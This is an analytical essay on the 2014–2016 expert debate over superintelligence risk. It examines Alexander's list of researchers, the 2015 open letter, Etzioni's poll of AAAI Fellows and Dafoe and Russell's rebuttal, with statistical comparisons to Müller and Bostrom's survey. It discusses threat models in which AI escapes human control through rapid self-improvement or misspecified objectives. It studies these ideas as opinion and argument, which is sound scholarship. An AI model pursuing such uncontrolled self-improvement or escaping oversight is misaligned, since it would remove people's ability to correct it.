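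Researchers were also afraid for their field. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades", and Lanier described the same cycle of "AI winters", in which promises fail, funding dries up and careers end. If the public expected superintelligence soon, it might be disappointed again or frightened into demanding restrictions. Alexander reported that sceptics kept saying that banning AI research would be foolish. He agreed, and said that the leaders of what he called the AI risk movement did too. Russell compared work on control to nuclear fusion researchers' work on containment, which they regard as one of the main problems of their field rather than an attack on it.

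Both complaints are about the effects of talking about superintelligence, not about whether it would be dangerous. A warning can be correct and still reduce a field's funding. Those effects could in principle be measured, but Lanier gave no figures showing that concern about superintelligence had taken money or attention from anything else. Critics made the charge again after 2023, in a different form and more forcefully.

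### Doubts about fast self-improvement

AI researchers said less in public about the speed of self-improvement, on which Bostrom's case partly rests, than about dates or motives. Popular Science displayed one relevant quotation, without naming the speaker, which said that superintelligence "isn't something that will be created suddenly or by accident". Brooks's aircraft example suggests a reason it would not be sudden. If every advance needs new mathematics and a round of experiments, a machine that thinks faster must still wait for the experiments. Lanier objected to arguments from accelerating progress because acceleration does not help predict when a goal will be reached if nobody knows how far away it is.

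The bluntest critic was Edward Geist, a specialist in nuclear security rather than an AI researcher. He wrote in 2015 that the claim that machines could gain "demonic powers" required extraordinary evidence, especially when researchers had struggled to build machines that showed much intelligence. Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes the passage. Muehlhauser's index lists a reply to Geist by Olle Häggström defending the plausibility of superhuman AI.

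The main argument for a fast rise was much older. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every such activity would therefore design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His reasoning shows that there would be feedback, but not how strong it would be. Suppose a system's first redesign of itself makes it 10 per cent more able. If every later redesign also adds 10 per cent, the system is about 117 times as able after 50 redesigns. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent.

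Nobody in 2015 had the measurements to decide between these cases, and researchers who took the subject seriously also disagreed. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, expected an explosion in the speed at which artificial minds run, but "not necessarily" one in their intelligence. A slow rise would weaken the case for urgency, but a badly written objective could still do harm.

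### The open letter of January 2015

Many people on both sides of these arguments signed the same open letter. The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015 and published the letter on 11 January (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a short text that describes AI research as making steady progress with huge potential benefits. It recommends more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, which it calls important and timely: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not propose a ban, pause or regulation, and it does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

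Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote a longer document that accompanied the letter and later came out separately as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They give examples of worthwhile research, stressing that the list is not exhaustive. The examples range from the decisions of driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and unemployment to the possibility that people might one day lose control of superintelligent systems, so a researcher who cared only about driverless cars could sign the letter in good faith.

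CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatories on the first day. The number had reached nearly 7,000 by the time the AAAI's magazine printed the letter that winter, and the Future of Life Institute (2015) page for it shows 11,251. The signatories included Bostrom, Hawking, Musk, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Thomas Dietterich, who was then president of the AAAI, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun and Etzioni were also among the earliest to sign. On 15 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced his $10 million for the kind of research the letter described.

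Tegmark, who co-founded the Institute, wanted a text that could unite people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk with people like Etzioni, who felt one-sided coverage was giving the field a bad name. He succeeded, but only because signing did not commit anyone to Bostrom's argument. Etzioni signed within weeks of publishing his article against that argument. Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, who founded the AI company Vicarious, were the ninth and tenth to sign. Popular Science reported soon afterwards that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence.

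By signing, several prominent critics endorsed research on keeping AI under human direction and said that it could begin at once. Brooks, by contrast, called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time".

### Alexander's list

Naam's post quoted only unconcerned researchers, and Alexander answered it with a list of researchers who took the other view. He included only "the most prestigious researchers", by which he meant full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or very well-respected scientists at large companies. They had to work in AI and machine learning and have made several strong statements in support of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is a supposed point at which machines begin to improve themselves beyond human ability. Ten living researchers qualified, along with Turing and Good.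 Alexander thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for their suggestions.

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training programs by reward). He told a Future of Life Institute conference that intelligent machines "will not be under our control" and that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable".

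But "and/or" also covers people who were not worried at all. Hans Moravec, formerly of Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote mainly that progress was astonishingly fast, and said little about danger except that he was not "in the super-optimistic camp". For Moravec, and for Davison's colleague Murray Shanahan, Alexander relied on Amazon's descriptions of their books rather than their own words. Many of the quotations also predate *Superintelligence*, so they are not reactions to it.

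The list refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher was concerned, though Russell's name alone would have done so. It is less reliable as a count of worried researchers. Only five of the ten (Russell, Legg, Omohundro, Shanahan and Davison) appear among the early signatories of the open letter that the AAAI's magazine printed, although the others may have signed later. But using the early signatures to identify worried researchers would wrongly include Etzioni and leave out Sutton.

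### How far apart the two sides were

Alexander did not want his list to suggest a feud. He argued that sceptics and believers alike thought a few bright people should start preliminary work on the problem, without panic or bans. He thought the two sides disagreed about when to start preparing, not about when human-level AI would arrive. The statements he collected, together with those of Brooks and Ng, allow a rough test of this view.

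| Researcher | When human-level AI or beyond might arrive | Work on the danger now |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Most likely centuries | A waste of time |
| Ng | Perhaps hundreds or thousands of years for AI that turns evil | Not productive, but no objection to others studying it |
| LeCun | Very far in the future | Think about it, design precautions and set guidelines |
| Horvitz | No date given | Worth time and effort even if the chance is small |
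| McAllester | Nobody can predict; possibly a couple of decades | Prudent |
| Sutton | A significant chance within the lifetimes of his audience | Set up social, legal and political mechanisms |
| Legg | Mid-2020s | Prepare carefully in advance |

Alexander is largely right about LeCun and Horvitz. LeCun was perhaps the most prominent sceptic, but he supported "precautionary measures" even against a very unlikely and distant risk, and he compared them to the bioethics panels that scientists set up before genetic engineering was in wide use. Alexander does not give a source for the passage. It probably comes from the Popular Science article, because it ends with a reference to something Bengio had written, and the article introduces Bengio as the person LeCun had just mentioned. If so, Alexander took some of his best evidence from an article he criticised as one-sided.

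He is wrong about timing, at least for these people. The critics who gave a figure spoke of centuries, and the researchers on his own list mostly spoke of decades. As evidence that the sides did not differ on timing, he noted that Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Armstrong all expected human-level AI later than the average respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey. But none of those three is on his list, and the survey's respondents were not the critics. Some worried people did have long timelines, but Legg's and Brooks's timelines were still far apart.

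Russell was also asking for far more than "a couple of bright people". He expected control and safety to become central to AI as the field matured, much as containment is central to fusion research. Etzioni's article disputes that the danger exists, and he did not withdraw that objection by signing a general letter. Alexander conceded that there were "very serious differences of opinion" about how quickly to act. He attributed them mostly to whether people expected a "hard takeoff", a rise to superintelligence so fast that nobody could prepare once it had begun, and he doubted that most researchers with opinions on the subject had understood that possibility.

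The rhetoric exaggerated the disagreement over whether anyone should study the problem, but researchers did disagree about dates and about whether a machine without ambitions could be dangerous. Alexander's method also favours agreement to some extent, because he compared the sceptics' longer answers with the headlines about them, and people tend to add qualifications in a long interview that they leave out of a short one.

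### What a list of names can show

Each of these collections reflects its compiler's choice of whom to quote. Popular Science chose its four researchers for their work in machine learning rather than for opinions they had already published, which is fairer than most, but two of the four ran the same company. Alexander looked for people on one side because Naam had quoted people on the other. Even if all the quotations are accurate, they don't show which view was more common.

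Suppose 2,000 researchers met Alexander's standard of prestige. He could have published the same ten names whether 1 per cent of them (20 people) or 70 per cent (1,400) were worried about superintelligence. A journalist could just as easily have found ten eminent sceptics.

One of Alexander's readers, Harald K, suggested that people who believe in superintelligence may be more likely to enter AI, just as people who are optimistic about finding life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that nobody could fairly dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave no one to trust. His reply is a good reason to listen to the researchers' arguments, but it does not help estimate how many of them agree.

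Russell said that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were telling him in private that the issue was serious. He was well placed to know, but people who agreed with him were probably also the most likely to confide in him, and outsiders have no way to check. He also acknowledged in a 2015 lecture that some in the mainstream AI community dismissed the concern, according to Krakovna's summary, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (2015). The open letter had thousands of signatories, but it can't show what share of AI researchers agreed with it, because the signatories included students, artists and filmmakers, and nobody counted the AI researchers who read it and decided not to sign.

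## Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows and the reply by Dafoe and Russell

In March 2016 Etzioni put the same question to a defined group of senior researchers and counted the answers, which neither Naam nor Alexander had tried. His result therefore did not depend on whom he chose to quote. The respondents were Fellows of the AAAI, whom the association honours for "significant, sustained contributions" to AI, usually over ten years or more. He asked them only when superintelligence would arrive, but that September he presented the result as evidence about the threat from it.

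### The question and the answers

The AAAI sent the anonymous survey to 193 Fellows on Etzioni's behalf, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), and 80 of them (41 per cent) responded. The survey's only question named Bostrom, gave his definition of superintelligence and ended with "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
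| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the percentage of Fellows who gave each answer, and the counts can be calculated from the total of 80. The survey was anonymous, but 44 respondents chose to give their names, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig and Edward Feigenbaum, a Turing Award winner from Stanford. Etzioni did not report which answer any of them gave, so the names are evidence only of the respondents' standing.

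Etzioni also asked the Fellows when superintelligence would arrive, but not how sure they were. A Fellow might have seen a 40 per cent chance that it would arrive within 25 years, by 2041, a 45 per cent chance that it would come later and a 15 per cent chance that it would never come. Her best answer would have been "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted her among those who did not foresee superintelligence, despite the 40 per cent chance she gave it of arriving by 2041.

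The same answer covered everything from 2042 to the remote future. One respondent commented, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, wrote that many respondents would have chosen "several centuries from now" if Etzioni had offered it, though he gave no number. Etzioni would have gained most from that option, because if half the Fellows had chosen it, he would have had a serious argument against starting work on the problem soon.

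"Never" is also unclear, because a Fellow might tick it if she thinks no machine could be so intelligent or if she expects people to decide against building one. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) thought the ambiguous question and broad answers made it very difficult to draw many conclusions. He had an interest in the matter, since he had just surveyed AI and robotics researchers himself.

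Bostrom's name in the question may also have affected the answers. Some Fellows had strong feelings about him, and one called him "a professional scare monger" in the comments. Nobody has tested whether Fellows would have answered differently if Etzioni had given the definition without naming him.

### From dates to danger

MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's article on 20 September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to the subtitle, anyone who asks "the people who should really know" will find that few of them believe AI is a threat. Neither the headline nor the subtitle mentions when superintelligence might arrive, although the article is mostly about that. Woord's *Read Aloud the Text Content*, an anonymous repost on a text-to-speech site, reproduces the article. Etzioni summed up the poll by writing that,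 according to 92.5 per cent of respondents, superintelligence is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

To get from that sentence to the headline, a reader has to supply a premise that Etzioni did not state. In full, the inference runs:

1. Of the 80 Fellows, 74 (92.5 per cent) expect superintelligence in more than 25 years or never.
2. Anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.
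3. People who place something beyond the foreseeable horizon do not consider it a threat to humanity.
4. Therefore, few experts consider superintelligence a threat to humanity.

The inference fails at its unstated premise. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 40 years would tick "more than 25 years" whether she thought it would probably kill everyone or looked forward to it. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" presumably saw no threat from superintelligence, but the other 60 may have held any view, so the answers are consistent with any share of worried respondents from zero to 75 per cent.

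The "foreseeable horizon" is another weakness in Etzioni's argument. He gave no reason for placing it at 25 years, and people routinely plan further ahead, for instance when they start paying into a pension at 30. The phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean that the Fellows could see 25 years ahead and saw no superintelligence, which would be reassuring about that period, or that nobody can see that far, in which case the lack of a forecast is not reassuring.

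Etzioni's own claims were weaker than the headline. He listed "the potential risk of superintelligence" among the "many valid concerns about AI", together with its effect on jobs and its use in weapons. He concluded that the available data did not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon. His poll does support that conclusion, apart from the difficulties with the question. Editors often write headlines, so he may not have chosen this one. The magazine had softened it by 2019, since AI Impacts lists the article as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". But the new headline is still a claim about threat, and Etzioni had no more evidence for it than for the original.

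An editor isn't solely to blame, though. Etzioni introduced the poll by contrasting philosophy with risk assessment, which he called "a data-driven statistical exercise", and then asked what the data showed. That encouraged readers to take the figures as evidence about risk. *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, BioEdge's summary of the article for readers interested in bioethics, gives the answer as "Not much", although Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about malign superintelligence.

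The appeal to data is also less persuasive than it sounds. Actuaries estimate risks from records of past cases, such as deaths or house fires. There are no past cases of superintelligence, and a poll of opinions is not a substitute for them. Etzioni accepted that surveys have "limited scientific value" and that their results depend on the wording and the choice of respondents, but he defended using one by pointing out that Bostrom had done the same.

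Etzioni had some evidence of another kind. Programs already beat everyone at chess and Go, but none had scored above 60 per cent on science questions for eighth-graders, who are about 13. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for the best result, and the teams attempted only the multiple-choice part of the exam. The scores were a good measure of how far AI was from general competence in 2016, but they didn't show how fast the gap was closing or what would happen once it closed.

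Etzioni wrote that Bostrom did not give his survey's response rates or the wording of its questions, but Müller and Bostrom's paper has both. He also objected that the survey relied on data collected in Greece, but only the small group from the Greek AI association really fits that description. His case for a different sample was stronger. As Walsh pointed out, few of the respondents were leading experts, and the largest group came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants might be inclined to expect it early. Asking the AAAI Fellows was a sensible way to correct for that.

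### Headlines, urgency and priorities

Etzioni was responding to the press as well as to Bostrom. He began by quoting a warning in the Guardian that "we're like children playing with a bomb" and a Newsweek headline, "Artificial Intelligence Is Coming, and It Could Wipe Us Out". Readers could easily take such lines to mean that the danger was close, and Etzioni thought Bostrom had greatly influenced them.

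He had a point, because the bomb is Bostrom's own comparison, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* and the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) both printed the sentence. Bostrom went on to say that people have "little idea when the detonation will occur", though anyone who holds the device to an ear can hear "a faint ticking sound". In the first half, Bostrom carefully acknowledges ignorance about dates, but the ticking undoes this somewhat, because a ticking bomb usually goes off soon. BioEdge opened its summary by asking readers whether they would live long enough for a superintelligent AI to enslave them, and reported that Bostrom often made headlines with predictions that they might.

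The poll is a relevant reply to anyone who had that impression. None of the 80 Fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and only six expected it within 25.

How far off the danger is also affects what researchers should work on first. Money that a laboratory spends on a danger a century away cannot go to work on unemployment or autonomous weapons. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, as Slate Star Codex reported, 63 per cent of machine-learning researchers rated work on Russell's problem as less valuable at that time than other work in the field, although many accepted that the problem was real. Someone can therefore agree with Bostrom about the danger and still think, as Etzioni does, that other work should come first.

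Etzioni himself seems to have come close to that position. He told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a timescale of 50 or 100 years or more, but he objected to treating it as urgent. A Fellow who shared this view would have ticked "more than 25 years" and still regarded the danger as a legitimate concern, so Etzioni's own view is a counterexample to the premise behind the headline.

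It also brings Etzioni closer to the people he was criticising. Two advocates of safety research wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted research to begin because they thought making such machines safe would take several decades of study and coordination. The disagreement is then about how long preparation will take, which Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about.

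### What Dafoe and Russell replied

By 2 November, six weeks after the article, MIT Technology Review had published the reply by Dafoe and Russell, and Etzioni had responded to it. The magazine described Dafoe as an assistant professor at Yale. He was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which mentioned this in its own notice of the exchange. The affiliation doesn't affect the merit of his arguments, but readers of a defence of Bostrom might have wanted to know about it.

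Dafoe and Russell's main objection was that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat to humanity, and the poll's wording confirms this. They added that Bostrom had asked such a question, and cited responses from the most-cited researchers in his survey to show that many leading researchers took the danger seriously. The contrast is fair, except that Müller and Bostrom asked about the impact of human-level machines, not superintelligence.

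Dafoe and Russell also respond to the suggestion that Bostrom's case depends on an early date. They quote his statement that it does not, and note his opinion that the median forecasts in his own survey "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". Bostrom thought the experts he surveyed were probably giving too little weight to a long wait, so a poll in which most Fellows expect one is consistent with his view. If most Fellows had said "several centuries", his argument for the danger would have been unaffected. His argument for starting work soon would have been much weaker, but an answer of "more than 25 years" hardly weakens it.

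This defence applies better to Bostrom's book than to his 1998 paper, which argued for an early date. But Etzioni was criticising the book, so it was fair for Dafoe and Russell to base their reply on it.

Their most effective point is that Russell was one of the 80 respondents and had ticked "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reasoning he was therefore an expert who saw no threat, although few computer scientists had warned about it more publicly. This one case is enough to refute the inference, but it does not show how many of the other 53 Fellows who gave that answer agreed with Russell. Dafoe and Russell thought Etzioni's conclusion would "presumably" surprise many of them too. They had no evidence of that, and the respondent who wrote the "scare monger" comment was evidently not worried.

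Dafoe and Russell were less fair about Etzioni's motives. They wrote that he designed a survey in which most people could be expected to choose "more than 25 years", and then sprang "his trap". Walsh, who also criticized the question, says Etzioni wanted to see whether researchers outside the small field of artificial general intelligence would be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Nothing in the published exchange shows that Etzioni meant to trick anyone, and he would have written the same article if he had just worded the question carelessly.

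Dafoe and Russell also offered an alternative headline for the same results: "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". The figure is correct, since 60 of the 80 Fellows chose a time period rather than "never". But a Fellow who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive in more than 25 years does not necessarily consider it inevitable. The headline would have been almost as misleading as Etzioni's, though it works as a joke about how much a writer can read into four answer choices.

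### Three comparisons

Dafoe and Russell rely on comparisons with climate change, nuclear accidents and Rutherford's mistake about atomic energy. The comparisons support different points, some better than others.

Dafoe and Russell asked whether it is safe to disregard a possible catastrophe just because most experts think it is more than 25 years away. If it were, they wrote, people would also have to disregard the dangers of climate change and scold anyone who mentioned them. This is a good answer to a general rule that distant dangers don't matter, because hardly anyone would accept such a rule once they saw what else it implied.

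It gives much less reason to think that superintelligence is as pressing as climate change. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air, they understand how it traps heat, and they have records of the warming so far. The gas also accumulates, so each year of delay makes the eventual problem worse. Nobody in 2016 could measure anything comparable for superintelligence. The two writers for the World Economic Forum had made the comparison more carefully in 2014, saying only that both problems need decades of work before the worst effects arrive. A sceptic can dispute that by arguing that control methods will be quick to develop or that the work can't usefully start yet.

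Dafoe and Russell used the nuclear comparison to answer Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions "often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They pointed out that engineers who study meltdowns are not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity, and that Bostrom expected enormous benefits from AI if people could control it. Russell added in 2019 that if AI offered no benefits, nobody would be trying to build it and there would be no danger to discuss. He also argued that if its makers fail to deal with the risks, there may be no benefits. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, nuclear growth slowed sharply, and the capacity added each year from 1991 to 2010, net of closures, was about a tenth of what it had been just before the accident.

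This is a convincing reply to Etzioni's sentence. His complaint would be stronger if it were about delay. In an interview in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Etzioni cited more than 35,000 deaths a year on American highways and studies suggesting that driverless cars could prevent a substantial fraction of them. If they could prevent half, each year of delay caused by public fear would mean over 17,000 avoidable deaths. That is a strong objection to stopping AI research, but Dafoe and Russell were asking readers to support research on control. The objection hardly applies to such research, unless talking about the danger frightens the public into demanding more than that.

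The comparison is also limited because nuclear engineers know from past accidents that a reactor can melt down. Dafoe and Russell used it to show that people can study a technology's risks and still want the technology, and that point holds even if superintelligence turns out to be harmless. But they also wrote that Chernobyl suggests it may be unwise to claim "that a powerful technology entails no risks". Etzioni had not claimed this, and had named several risks of AI, including superintelligence.

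The Rutherford story was Russell's usual reply to confident predictions of a long wait, and he had used it against Brooks two years before. It applies best to the 20 Fellows who answered "never", since Rutherford too had dismissed something that turned out to be possible. It applies less to the 54 who answered "more than 25 years", because their answer allows for a breakthrough in the 2040s. It does cast doubt on treating 25 years as a "foreseeable horizon". If the leading authority on the atom could not foresee a breakthrough one day away, the Fellows' forecasts for 2041 deserve some caution. So do predictions that a breakthrough will come.

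Russell returned to the "never" answer in 2019, after AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, had stated in a report that superhuman robots were probably impossible. He wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had not said this in public before, and compared the statement to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He also asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. This is a strong objection to a Fellow who meant that superintelligence is impossible, but not to one who meant that people will decide not to build it. Etzioni himself would probably not have chosen "never", since he told Ford that he was a materialist, that he regarded thought as a form of computation and that people would likely build machines with general intelligence eventually.

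### The case for danger in the reply

Dafoe and Russell devoted most of their reply to what the poll did not show. They named Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, who had all pointed to the risks and, as far as Dafoe and Russell knew, had never called superintelligence imminent. These examples are a fair answer to the view that only outsiders such as Musk and Hawking were concerned, but they are no better than Alexander's list as a guide to how many researchers were concerned.

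Dafoe and Russell wrote only a few sentences about the danger itself, near the end of their reply. They said the risk comes from the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of using an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, and does not require a malevolent machine. They wrote that Wiener had stated the problem in 1960 and that nobody had solved it. They did not address Etzioni's 2014 objection that intelligence doesn't bring autonomy with it. A reader who doubted the danger would learn from the reply that the Fellows had not confirmed those doubts, but would need Bostrom's book or Russell's other writing for arguments against them.

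### Etzioni's response

Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, is a single friendly paragraph. He said he was "delighted" that he and his critics agreed on three points.

Etzioni began his response by addressing Dafoe and Russell's accusation that he had attacked Bostrom under the pretext of disputing his survey. His article, published while Trump was running for president, had quoted an anonymous Fellow who was tempted to call Bostrom "the 'Donald Trump' of AI". Etzioni wrote that he should not have used the quotation and had not meant to endorse it. He had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted the apology. The Future of Humanity Institute called the response constructive.

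The apology was a real concession, and nobody disputed it. The other two points of agreement are doubtful. Etzioni wrote that scientists should assess statements about AI risk using data, and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". Dafoe and Russell had complained that his data were about a different topic, so they could agree with the principle and still deny that he had followed it.

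Etzioni also wrote that he, Dafoe and Russell all thought the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work, a worry that a White House report on AI had partly eased. But Dafoe and Russell meant stories in which a machine becomes conscious and turns evil, whereas Etzioni had mainly objected to the impression that superintelligence was near. His new wording was kinder to Bostrom than his article, in which he had traced the frightening headlines to Bostrom's influence. Misrepresentation by journalists would be a poor reason to criticise Bostrom.

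Etzioni did not explain why he had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates, or why 25 years should count as the limit of what anyone can foresee. He also did not mention Russell's answer to the poll. He said that he and his critics differed on many details and that "time will tell". By 2041 we will know whether the six Fellows who expected superintelligence by then were right. But waiting is an unsatisfactory way to find out whether superintelligence is dangerous, because Dafoe and Russell worried that the mistake might be impossible to undo.

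Etzioni's views did not change much afterwards. On 19 November he told an audience at TEDxSeattle that doomsday headlines were "distractions from the real concerns", and named jobs and autonomous weapons as examples, according to GeekWire (2016). He called AlphaGo "nothing more than a fancy calculator" and said that his six-year-old son was more autonomous than any AI system. These arguments were about whether AI is dangerous, and they addressed Russell's concerns more directly than the poll had. Two years later he told Ford that general AI was still very far away and that people should have "fewer imaginary problems and more real ones", and he described achievements he would treat as signs that general AI was approaching.

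Russell was still answering the September article in 2019, when he again quoted its sentence about the neglected benefits of AI. By then he suspected that many of his colleagues' denials came from "tribalism", an instinct to defend their field against anything that looked like an attack.

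## Whether the two surveys agree

Dafoe and Russell wrote in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni's results are "entirely consistent" with the ones Bostrom cites. If so, Etzioni had not refuted Bostrom even on dates, the only subject he asked about. They based this on a separate "detailed analysis". The Future of Humanity Institute mentioned the analysis in its notice of the exchange, but did not describe the method and reported only the weaker finding that the two surveys were "similar". Dafoe and Russell gave a short version of the argument in their reply. More than half of Bostrom's respondents gave dates over 25 years away for even a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI, so most of Etzioni's should be expected to choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. The published tables are detailed enough to test this.

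### Dates

Etzioni polled the Fellows in March 2016, so his 25-year cutoff falls in March 2041. The fairest comparison is with the 29 TOP100 respondents, who were also senior researchers. Their median year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2050, so at least half of those who gave a year chose 2050 or later. HLMI is a lower standard than superintelligence, so superintelligence could hardly come first. If the TOP100 respondents had answered Etzioni's question based on when they thought superintelligence would be as likely as not, about half or more would have ticked "more than 25 years" or "never", compared with 92.5 per cent of the Fellows.

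"Half or more" is a loose prediction, but the earlier survey also asked how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI, which allows a closer one. For each possible year *t* in which HLMI might arrive, multiply the chance of its arriving then by the chance that superintelligence follows before the cut-off, and add up the results:

P(superintelligence by 2041) = Σ P(HLMI arrives in year *t*) × P(superintelligence follows within 2041 − *t* years)

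Each group's median answers come from Müller and Bostrom. The last two columns of the table show what follows for a hypothetical respondent who gave exactly those answers, with her probability spread evenly between the dates she named.

| Group | 50% chance of HLMI | Chance of HLMI by March 2041 | Chance of superintelligence by March 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2048 | 39% | 11% |
| AGI | 2040 | 52% | 22% |
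| EETN | 2050 | 38% | 10% |
| TOP100 | 2050 | 36% | 8% |
| All | 2040 | 51% | 17% |

None of these imaginary respondents would have told Etzioni that superintelligence would arrive within 25 years. The last column is probably a little high, since Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass everyone in most professions, which is less than Bostrom's definition requires. Real respondents' answers varied far more than the medians. In the comments on the PT-AI website, Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025, while Marios Daoutis spoke of the next 50 to 100 years. A few people with Yamakawa's expectations would account for the six Fellows who chose 10 to 25 years.

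Dafoe and Russell are therefore right about the dates, but Etzioni's answer categories were so broad that the two surveys could easily agree. His result fits the AGI group, the most optimistic of the four, as well as it fits TOP100. His survey would have clearly contradicted the earlier one only if a large share of Fellows had expected superintelligence within 25 years. Because the categories were so broad, Etzioni also could not show that the Fellows expected superintelligence later than Bostrom's respondents did.

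Their short version of the argument has two small faults. They compare "more than half" of Bostrom's respondents with the 67.5 per cent of Fellows who ticked "more than 25 years". But the Fellows who ticked "never" don't expect superintelligence within 25 years either, so the right figure is 92.5 per cent, and the match is less close than it looks. The claim about "more than half" is also safer for TOP100 than for the whole sample, whose median was 2040. It holds for the whole sample if the 25 years start with Müller and Bostrom's survey, but may not if they start in March 2016, because many people could have answered 2040 exactly.

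The answer "more than 25 years" could hide a larger disagreement. TOP100's mean year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2072, only 22 years after the median, and the form accepted no year before 2012. The answers above the median therefore exceed 2050 by at most about 1,170 years in total. An answer of 2300 or later accounts for at least 250 of those years, so at most four of the 29 respondents can have given one. If many Fellows had centuries in mind, as some of their comments suggest, they either disagreed sharply with TOP100 or expected a very long gap between HLMI and superintelligence. Russell reported his own answer as "more than 25 years", which suggests that the Fellows chose one of four options. AI Impacts raises the possibility that they instead entered numbers, which Etzioni then grouped, in which case he had the figures to settle the matter.

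### The Fellows who answered "never"

A quarter of the Fellows said that superintelligence would never arrive. In the earlier survey, 4.1 per cent ticked "never" for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI and 16.5 per cent did so for a 90 per cent chance. Neither figure is exactly equivalent to the Fellows' answer, because "never" at the 50 per cent mark means thinking that HLMI will more likely than not never exist, and at the 90 per cent mark it means only giving that outcome more than a 10 per cent chance.

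A Fellow who chose the answer she thought likeliest of Etzioni's four would pick "never" only if she gave it at least a 25 per cent chance. Asked about the same machine in the earlier survey, she would tick "never" at the 90 per cent mark, and also at the 50 per cent mark if she gave "never" more than a 50 per cent chance. If the two surveys had asked similar people about the same machine, Etzioni's figure should have fallen between the earlier survey's two figures for "never", 4.1 and 16.5 per cent, but it was 25 per cent.

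Some of the excess could be chance. If the 80 respondents were a random sample of the 193 Fellows, the standard error on 20 out of 80 would be

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 80) × √((193 − 80) ÷ (193 − 1)) ≈ 0.037

The second factor corrects for the sample being a large part of the population. The 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of 25 per cent, from roughly 18 to 32 per cent. The earlier survey also has a sampling error. With both errors included, the 8.5 percentage point gap at the 90 per cent mark is almost exactly as large as the margin of error, so chance could just explain it, but chance could not explain the 21-point gap at the 50 per cent mark.

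But the Fellows chose whether to reply, so those who did were not a random sample. If none of the 113 who did not reply would have said "never", the true figure for all 193 is 10 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 69 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the interval of 18 to 32 per cent does not account for this self-selection.

Apart from chance, the excess has three plausible explanations: Etzioni allowed only one answer, asked different people, and asked about a more capable machine.

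When a survey allows only one answer, someone with moderate doubts may answer "never". A Fellow might think there is a 40 per cent chance that superintelligence will never come, a 35 per cent chance that it will come after 2041 and a 25 per cent chance that it will come before then. Her most likely single answer is "never", although she thinks superintelligence will probably arrive. Müller and Bostrom's survey would have recorded a year for her at the 50 per cent mark and "never" only at the 90 per cent mark. This can explain why Etzioni's figure is so far above 4.1 per cent, the share who answered "never" at the 50 per cent mark. It can't explain why his figure is also above 16.5 per cent, the share at the 90 per cent mark, because that share would already include everyone with as much doubt as she has.

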